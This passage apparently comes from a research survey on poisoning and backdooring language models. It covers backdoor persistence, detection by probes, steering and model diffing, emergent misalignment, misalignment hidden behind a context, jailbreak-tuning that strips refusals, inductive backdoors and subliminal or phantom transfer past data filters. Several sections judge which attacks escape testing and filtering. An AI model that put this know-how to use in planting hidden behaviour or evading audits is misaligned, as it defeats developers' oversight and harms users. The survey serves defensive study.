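Δ = log p(French word | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(French word | fake trigger)

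A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. They ran the same test without triggers, replacing a head's output on English text with its output on French text, to find the heads that normally tell the model which language to write in. They then compared the top ten heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

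J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were shared. Chance would give less than 0.01. Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at German both with and without the trigger. Switching them off had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that they default to it.

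Lasnier and colleagues didn't try to remove the backdoors. If their account is right, deleting the components that carry out the triggered behaviour would also damage an ability the developer wants to keep. Further training on normal text should preserve those components because the model uses them for that ability. Removing the backdoor only requires breaking the connection from the trigger to the components, but clean training that never includes the trigger would probably do little to change that connection.

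*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on the 8-billion-parameter model, reports that the trigger's signal travels through most of the network separately from the model's ordinary representation of language, and that the two combine only at the final layer. A defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the signal, but a defender might be able to block its separate route without harming the model's French.

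All of this concerns a harmless backdoor that switches language, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support for the idea that they do. It reports that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did after pre-training, and the models it studied included backdoored model organisms.

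Persistence looks most likely when the model is large, when later training never touches the trigger, and when that training doesn't push directly against the planted behaviour. Controlling the training examples also helps a great deal. The evidence is least consistent for size. Hu and colleagues found that persistence increased steadily with size, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size for only one of their attacks, which leaked private instructions. Neither group trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far larger.

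### Probes and steering

The Sleeper Agents models also gave defenders something to practise on. Within months, Anthropic researchers reported in a post called *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very basic detector worked on them. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a

If the score is high, the model may be about to misbehave. The Anthropic team found the weights by comparing activations for opposite answers to a few general questions, so they needed no examples of the trigger.

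This may not work as well on a real attack. Hubinger's team taught its models two sharply different ways of behaving, with many consistent examples of each, which may have marked the activations more clearly than a few poisoned documents in a large corpus might. The questions also have to pick up some internal sign of wrongdoing, and a model that has only learned to associate a phrase with a command may not have one. *LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of Gaperon, warns that ordinary probes can miss the part of a model's activity that carries a rare trigger. A probe can also flag a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release.

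In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether steering with the probe's direction could also switch a backdoor off in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way or the other. Steering along the direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

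This is consistent with the earlier result, because a direction can indicate that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger could simply filter it out. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so this sort of defence may do more damage than those tests show.

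### Comparing a model with a clean copy

Someone with the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining the weights themselves, because companies often release weights without the training data and nobody can collect examples of an attack they haven't thought of. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

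In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) reproduced the Sleeper Agents coding backdoor, with the same trigger, in a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code. Kumar used the model to compare two kinds of sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kumar applied one kind to the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and the other only to the difference between their activations.

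The difference-based tool won by a wide margin. The score combined precision P (the share of flagged inputs that contained the trigger), recall R (the share of triggered inputs that were flagged) and the false positive rate F:

score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − F)

Its best feature had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.40. The side-by-side tool's best feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

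The tool may be better than its recall of 0.25 suggests, because the scoring method allowed no higher recall. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than a quarter of them, and the highest possible F1 score was 0.40.

The more serious problem is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which one matched the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would face thousands of features and couldn't make that check. So the experiment is decent evidence that the backdoor leaves a clean signal in the difference between the two models, but little evidence that anyone could find it without knowing the trigger.

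Every method of this kind needs a trustworthy original model for comparison, so none works against the attacks of Zhang and Hu and their colleagues, which poison the base model itself. These methods also work poorly on models that people have modified for other reasons. Harabor and colleagues point to more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a backdoor.

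### Searching for the trigger

IARPA's TrojAI programme on backdoors concentrated on inspecting finished models without their training data. Its teams mostly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast, but according to Reese and colleagues it works best on small models when there are clean models for comparison, and gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion starts from bad behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

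Inversion can turn up a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with, because ordinary models contain accidental triggers. A network trained on images of cows mostly standing on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted backdoor. For large language models, Reese and colleagues say traditional detection methods are obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

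Later work on language models supports much of this pessimism. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models from six open ones, the largest with 70 billion parameters, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They assumed that the defender has the weights and already knows what bad behaviour to look for, an assumption that favours the defender.

The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes in its abstract that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Testing words one at a time often found the planted trigger, but it also found many other words with the same effect, because the crude fine-tuning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. Two gradient-based search methods never recovered the real trigger. A method based on how sharply each word disturbed the weights involved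 in refusal recovered it 42% of the time.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are ideas, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, which is similar to the trigger in Sleeper Agents. When they knew the bad behaviour, they could use their tools to identify the trigger in toy models, but not in more realistic ones.

### Whether the model organisms improved detection

Detection researchers have used the public model organisms. Anthropic's probes used the Sleeper Agents models, Kumar copied their trigger, and Shone and Dunlap tested their method on several kinds of organism. But TrojAI had been building models with known backdoors to test detectors since 2020, with public datasets and a leaderboard. It started with other kinds of model and could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in 2023. The Sleeper Agents models came out the next year, with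 backdoors that looked like something a real attacker might want.

A company that checks a fine-tuned model against an original it trusts has better tools than it had in 2023, but one whose pre-training data contained the poison has gained much less. Several detection methods also did well on simple model organisms and failed on harder ones, so a detector's success on a public model organism is weak evidence of how it would do against a careful attacker. Hughes and colleagues similarly criticize the field for mostly planting backdoors with cheap fine-tuning, which often damages a model so badly that nobody would deploy it.

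Some of the best available defences work without finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions, and asking a person to approve anything risky. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue the malicious command, and a monitor can block it then. A model that writes subtly insecure code is much harder for a monitor to catch, because the harmful output looks like ordinary work.

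## What does emergent misalignment tell an attacker that poisoning research did not?

In almost all the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples contained the kind of harm the attacker wanted. Schuster and colleagues, for instance, taught a code-completion tool to give bad encryption advice by training it on bad encryption advice. In February 2025, researchers reported that a model trained to write insecure code also suggested murder and praised Nazis. If training on one narrow kind of harm can produce others, an attacker may not have to write examples of the harm they want.

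### Insecure code and eight questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of this work, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests adapted from the Sleeper Agents data. Every training answer was code with a security flaw, without comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

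The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, so that gibberish didn't count as misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

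Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a class. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content. Secretly inserting a flaw into someone's program suggests malice in a way that giving a teacher a requested example doesn't.

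"Emergent Misalignment" also describes a version of the model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. This is an ordinary backdoor, except that the trigger switches on a general tendency to misbehave instead of a fixed output such as the label "speed limit".

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 fine-tuning datasets from this literature, 41 of which reportedly cause it. The 49 datasets cover 19 domains, including medical, legal and financial advice.

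### Why the harm spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers the best-developed explanation. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate unpleasant characters from the large amount of text by and about them. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes them more likely, and an easy way to do this is to make the model behave more like a character who would give them. Such a character also behaves badly on other subjects.

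They looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the type of tool Kumar used on a small sleeper agent. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Shifting the original GPT-4o's activations toward this feature made the model misaligned, and shifting a misaligned model's activations away from it improved that model's behavior. Some reasoning models trained to give bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought.

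This makes the result less mysterious. It is also discouraging for an attacker, who supplies only a hint of a character that comes from the model's pre-training.

### The reviewers' objection

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published, the first referee found the relation between emergent misalignment and data poisoning very unclear. Because the manuscript acknowledged that a few adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety, the referee asked whether most fine-tuning attacks would also count as emergent misalignment.

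Betley and colleagues argued that earlier fine-tuning attacks made models obey harmful requests, which is misuse, whereas their models harmed people who had asked for nothing harmful. They also argued that the effects of earlier poisoning had spread only to requests similar to the training data, while the effects they found spread to completely different subjects. The first referee accepted most of their argument, asked for a clearer definition of "safety", and recommended publication.

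The second referee still had substantial reservations after the first round of replies. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. The referee argued that if a narrow dataset can disturb that direction, widespread damage should be no surprise. Betley and colleagues replied that losing refusals is different from becoming malicious.

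The evidence favours Betley and colleagues on this point. Their models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, likewise saw little change on a standard test of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so a loss of refusals can't explain its misalignment.

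The reply is weaker as a claim about attacks. Rando and Tramèr's poisoning had already spread to any harmful request, and Wan and colleagues' had spread to tasks the attacker hadn't poisoned, so earlier generalization wasn't all that narrow. The effect was new, but the attacker still causes it by getting bad examples into the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, accordingly classifies emergent misalignment under harmful fine-tuning attacks.

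### What an attacker might gain

The first referee also observed, more importantly for security, that most poisoned data looks odd, whereas insecure code is a category that people understand and that occurs naturally. The referee expected the paper to prompt research on simple poisoning attacks of this kind. Wallace and colleagues needed a search procedure to write their concealed poison, and it often produced broken English, but an attacker can write bad advice without one.

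Data that causes emergent misalignment may also be harder to filter. A reviewer looking for violent or hateful text would find none in a set of flawed programs. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, so the examples that are hardest to catch work at least as well. Betley and colleagues say in their replies in the *Peer Review File* that OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data did not flag their datasets as malicious.

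That was true of the checks at the time. Dubiński and colleagues thank OpenAI for fine-tuning access without safety filters for the later experiments on conditional misalignment, so those results don't show what an ordinary customer could get past those filters.

### Patchy, conspicuous and hard to direct

A rate of 20% is low for an attack. Many of the backdoors in earlier sections worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs, and the 20% comes from eight questions that showed the effect well. The second referee pointed out that on 48 other questions, fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues responded with much higher figures for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact rate matters little for showing that the effect exists. That is reasonable for a scientific paper, but the rate matters to an attacker.

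The rate is also high enough to give the attack away. If a fraction r of answers is misaligned and a tester reads n independent answers, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A tester would notice a misaligned answer such as advice to hire a hitman. If 20% of answers are misaligned, reading ten gives an 89% chance of catching at least one. If 3% are, reading ten gives a 26% chance, and reading a hundred gives 95%.

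Attackers also have only some control over the result, through their choice of training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. But nobody has shown how to produce a particular harm on a particular occasion this way. Betley and colleagues told the referees that the misbehaviour is clearly not goal-directed.

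For some attackers, the spread of misalignment beyond the trained behaviour is a nuisance. Someone who wants a coding model to insert security flaws needs it to seem normal otherwise, and a model that also praises Nazis will not stay in use for long. The useful part for this attacker is the insecure code, and Schuster and colleagues had published a version of that attack in 2020.

### How much bad data it takes

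In most realistic cases, only a small share of the data is bad. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of different shares by mixing correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code examples (4,500) were insecure, or 25% of the health advice examples (1,500) were wrong. Earlier attacks needed far fewer bad examples. Wan and colleagues needed about 100 for their backdoor, and Qi and colleagues removed a chat model's refusals with ten.

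Wang and colleagues warn that 25% bad data is not a lower bound, since earlier poisoning attacks worked with far less. They also found that the unpleasant-character feature became more active with only 5% bad data, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. A developer who can monitor that feature gets an early warning. The result also suggests that the bad data had already changed models that looked clean on the test.

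### How easily it reverses

*Sleeper Agents* made persistence the main worry about backdoors. Emergent misalignment without a trigger seems to be much less persistent. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, rounds this to 0%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in about the same time.

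Kurita and colleagues' formula suggests why training on good examples would undo broad misalignment more easily than a sleeper agent's backdoor. A sleeper agent can learn good behaviour on ordinary prompts while keeping its bad behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger. A model that is misaligned on all prompts has no such separation, so almost any good example directly counteracts the bad behaviour it learned.

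After 180 steps of repair training, some kinds of misbehaviour still hadn't returned to normal on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject apparently suppressed the broader misbehaviour more than the insecure coding, the part an attacker may want.

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that reversal is easy:

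- *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that misalignment drops sharply on benign data, however long the bad training lasted.
- *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) reports low misalignment in three open models after most kinds of repair data, whatever had caused the problem.
- *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an exception, in which one narrow benign task did nothing to reverse misalignment from bad medical advice.

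Rao and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about rapid recovery. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and it seemed to recover after just 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Their experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but some of the fastest recoveries may reflect the style of the answers more than their content.

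Even so, direct attacks can be more durable. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports an attempt to repair a Llama 3.1 model that had been trained specifically to be unsafe. One round of training on a standard safety dataset lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63.

### Hiding the misalignment behind a context

Mixing in good data and retraining on good data both appeared to remove the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these methods had only hidden it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual eight questions both plainly and with a request to answer in a format that resembled code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

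| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code-like format, 20% insecure code | Code-like format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

A GPT-4o model appeared almost perfectly aligned on plain questions even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When the questions used the code-like format, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, and some misalignment remained at 5%. The answers were as broadly harmful as those in the original experiment and weren't limited to bad code.

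Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by changing its behaviour in general or by changing it only in similar contexts. Suppose a share p of the examples is bad. Training then lowers

p × L_bad + (1 − p) × L_good

where L_bad and L_good are the losses on the bad and good examples. Misbehaving everywhere lowers the first term but raises the second. Misbehaving only around code lowers the first and leaves the second alone, so good conversations teach the model to confine its bad behaviour. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on plain questions at 75% insecure code. Their good examples were also code, so the context gave the model less to go on.

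A second experiment used recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in the fish dishes only. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time when three of the questions had a maritime setting. It did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness, so a general quality check would have missed the problem.

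Retraining afterwards worked better than mixing. After retraining on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o misbehaved in 0.41% of its answers in the code-like format. That is about ten times the rate on plain questions but far below the rates in the table.

Stating a good reason for the insecure code reduces emergent misalignment but doesn't reliably prevent it. In the educational control, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

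Developers use a related technique called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% and has begun using it on its Claude models. In their own experiments, the instruction became a trigger for misalignment, as did some harmless instructions of a similar form. Training a model on its own answers, or including written reasoning, weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

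### Does hiding it make it useful?

Conditional misalignment weakens the objection that the effect is easy to spot. The calculation above assumed that a tester's questions bring out the misbehaviour at the usual rate. If the rate on plain questions is zero, asking more of them won't reveal it, and a tester who hasn't seen the bad data may not guess the right context. The attacker doesn't have to arrange this, because the victim's own good data hides the misbehaviour on plain questions.

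An attacker who supplies the bad examples also has some control over the context in which the model misbehaves, since that context resembles the examples. But it makes a poor trigger. People constantly ask coding models for code, so misbehaviour in that context would soon reach users. A rarer subject is safer for the attacker, but in the recipe experiment the rates of misbehaviour there were under 10%. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and gets a far higher success rate, and Betley and colleagues had already shown that a chosen trigger can control broad misalignment too.

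The result therefore matters more to defenders, who can test with prompts that resemble their own training data if they know which part of it to suspect. They may also be able to find evidence of the fine-tuning in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in ordinary chat data weakened these traces but left them readable. During training, the best defence in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) was to interleave carefully selected safety data. Interleaving is a form of mixing, so Dubiński and colleagues' warning applies to it too.

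### A more direct route to a harmful model

Many attackers want a capable model that will help them with something harmful. Emergent misalignment is a bad way to get one, because the resulting models usually still refuse harmful requests. A better method was public before Betley and colleagues announced their result.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful. OpenAI's checks had blocked simpler versions of the attack but missed this one. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 94% to 4%, and its answers were detailed enough to earn a nearly perfect harmfulness score. One researcher had the idea in a morning and carried it out that afternoon. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, extended the attack to models from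 Google and Anthropic, which showed near-maximum compliance and kept their general abilities mostly intact. They also found that as few as ten harmful examples could almost eliminate refusals in smaller open models.

A jailbreak-tuned model is useful to the person who made it, while an emergently misaligned one harms whoever uses it. An attacker has a reason to prefer emergent misalignment only if they want to harm users and don't much mind what form the harm takes. A saboteur who wants to embarrass a company might be one example.

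Bowen and colleagues also measured how vulnerability changes with size, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a line of the form

learned harm = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters and α depends on the model family and the share of poisoned data. For harmful requests, β was 0.063 after five passes through the data. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend was also statistically significant for political bias, but not for a date-triggered coding backdoor adapted from Sleeper Agents, which most of the GPT models they tried failed to learn at all.

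Emergent misalignment also tends to be stronger in larger models, except in Google's Gemma family, according to work that Betley and colleagues cite. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the exception was Gemma 2, whose larger versions were harder to poison than its smaller ones. They suggest this might be because Google trained those models on another model's outputs, but nobody has yet established whether other developers could copy the effect.

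## Can harmless-looking data now carry a backdoor?

Each bad example in the emergent misalignment experiments contained a fault, such as a security flaw or false medical advice, so a careful enough reviewer could have removed it. In December 2025, several of the same researchers reported that training on harmless answers can also change a model's character. They even built a backdoor whose trigger and bad behaviour appear nowhere in the training data, so a reviewer has no harmful example to remove.

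### Bird names and biographical facts

Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird, each answered with a name that people used in the nineteenth century but don't use today. Afterwards, the model behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. Training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

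Another of their datasets would interest an attacker more. It contains 90 facts about one person's life and tastes, such as a favourite composer. All of them match Adolf Hitler's biography, but no single fact is harmful or identifies him. After fine-tuning on them, the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

The researchers then hid this persona behind a trigger. They gave the biographical answers a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved examples, which made up 97% of the data. The resulting model behaved like Hitler in that format and behaved normally otherwise.

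Selected experiments also worked on open models, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-4.1, but the bird names had a much weaker effect on open models. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) retested the names on two small ones. Models trained only on 600 examples with outdated names showed a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of their answers.

### Why the model fills in the rest

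In a conventional backdoor, the training data pair a trigger with a behaviour and the model memorizes the pair. Betley and colleagues think that their models instead infer what kind of speaker would give the training answers, and take everything else about that speaker from pre-training. They put the argument in terms of probability:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name one time in ten, while a nineteenth-century speaker always would. After 20 outdated names, the data are 10²⁰ times more likely under the nineteenth-century persona, which outweighs almost any prior preference for the modern one.

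However, a speaker who talks as if it were the nineteenth century only when naming birds would fit the data equally well. Which persona the model learns depends on P(persona), how plausible each one was before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1's pre-training data contained many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably nobody with the narrower habit, so the general persona was probably easier to learn. The paper also cites work on bad medical advice, in which narrow misalignment required a larger change to the weights than broad misalignment to fit the data equally well.

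This is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, except that the character doesn't have to be a villain and the training answers don't have to be bad. It is also after the fact, and Betley and colleagues have no general theory that predicts what a given dataset will do. They suspect one would be hard to find.

### Triggers that the data never mention

The clearest inductive backdoor uses the *Terminator* films, in which the same actor plays a murderous machine in the first film, set in 1984, and a protective one in the sequels. Betley and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that match the protective machine. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous machine's goals. The training data contained neither the trigger year nor any malevolent goal, but the model had already learned from pre-training that the character was a killer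 in 1984.

Kaneko's proof about poisoned labels doesn't apply here, because the training examples don't resemble the triggered inputs.

They also trained a model to act like a different US president in response to each of a set of number strings. A number at a fixed position in the string showed where the president came in the order of presidents, so 16 meant Abraham Lincoln. They then tested strings for presidents they had left out of the training data. Some training runs failed completely. In the successful ones, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no matching change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the jump. However, an attacker can't choose which run the developer gets, and a reviewer would surely question the number strings.

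The Terminator dataset looks far more innocent, but it depends on a famous character who turns evil on a known cue. There are other such characters, but an attacker still can't pair any trigger with any behaviour, which a conventional backdoor allows. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues used undisguised poison to make a model recommend a specific weak encryption mode to one company. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the Terminator method could do the same.

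A little evidence suggests that inductive backdoors are also harder to find inside a model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes internal features that detected and controlled several kinds of conventional backdoor but barely responded to what it calls an inductive backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only two features reliably controlled the behaviour, and both concerned Hebrew text and Israel. This suggests the test used another of Betley and colleagues' datasets, in which training on Israeli dishes made a model's political answers partisan, so the result may not apply to the Terminator backdoor.

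### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that, unlike biographical facts about a person, has no apparent connection to what it teaches. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. In their experiments, this worked only if both models came from the same base model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

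*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that the signal appears to be in the rare places where teachers with different biases would have written different tokens. Hiding those places from the student mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns an internal push in one direction, similar to the pushes Harabor and colleagues used to try to switch off backdoors. Such a push could not induce some preferences, such as one for raccoons or giraffes, and those preferences did not transfer to the student either. An attacker therefore can't count on transferring a chosen trait.

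A backdoor can pass this way too, at least partly. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number sequences that contained no names or French, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which an ordinary text dataset doesn't include. The team also transferred the backdoor using only sampled numbers, with 4.5 million sequences and a teacher they had steered.

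Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it depends on LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A model that had picked up a preference for wolves named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, 19.9% with another company's system prompt, and 12.9% with none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

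*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the claim about LoRA is wrong. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student that trained all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA add-on did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so full fine-tuning only raises the amount of data an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues didn't overturn the finding about system prompts. That finding is still a problem for an attacker who can't see how the victim will deploy the model.

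### What the shared base model rules out

An outsider can't use number lists to poison the next model a company trains from scratch, because that model has no base the attacker could have copied. The attacker also can't use one company's model to poison another's effectively, because Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

This condition doesn't protect people who fine-tune public models such as Qwen or Gemma, since an attacker can download the same base. Hosted models aren't necessarily safe either. Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments worked reliably on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The condition may also make detection harder. A commenter on the LessWrong post *subliminal learning across models* worries that a monitor built on a different base model might never be able to detect the signal.

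### Filters that know the target

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a shared base model by replacing the numbers with short answers to ordinary requests. The teacher model was told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, when writing the answers, and the researchers then removed every answer with a detectable reference to that target. Models from other families still learned the preference from the remaining answers.

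They then tested defences under conditions very generous to the defender. In one, a language model filtered the data after it was told how the attack worked and which target to look for. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 trained on data from Google's Gemma 3. Attack success is the percentage of times the model named the target when asked about its favourite religion, country and so on. The baseline uses the same data with a random tenth removed.

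| Target | Poison flagged by informed filter (%) | Attack success, baseline | After informed filter | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4 | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3 | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 2.8 | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.8 | 50 | 56 | 44 |

The filter's detection rates are low partly because the researchers had already run a similar informed judge over every answer three times and discarded whatever it flagged. The more important result is that the preference survived this cleaning. Paraphrasing worked better than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" implies. It cut the success rate for Stalin from 33% to 8% and, on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

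Draganov and colleagues also ran the informed filters on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. The language model caught 100% of both the Hitler facts and the Israeli dishes. A simpler filter based on word frequencies caught all of the Hitler facts but none of the dishes. A defender who suspects Hitler can therefore easily remove the biographical poison. Draganov and colleagues report no results for uninformed filters on these two datasets, so it is unclear how well those would work. Someone who read all 90 facts together might well guess whom they describe, but someone who saw them one at a time among thousands of other examples probably would not.

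Phantom transfer has limits as an attack. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. When the researchers diluted the poison, success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, so a few poisoned documents in a large dataset would probably do nothing. The attack's strength was also hard to predict. Data from the same teacher made one Qwen model name Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while a newer Gemma model named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

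They also made a backdoored version, in which hints of Reagan in the prompt made models favour Catholicism. Using hints of Catholicism to make models favour Reagan worked much worse. Direct questions exposed the ordinary attack in every test, but they also raised suspicion about an unpoisoned model 30% of the time. The questions were much less effective on the backdoored models.

### Reading the dataset as a whole

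A filter that judges one answer at a time may miss a pattern visible across thousands of answers. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) represented the meaning of each poisoned answer as a list of numbers, subtracted the corresponding list for a clean model's answer, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked for the topics closest to that average.

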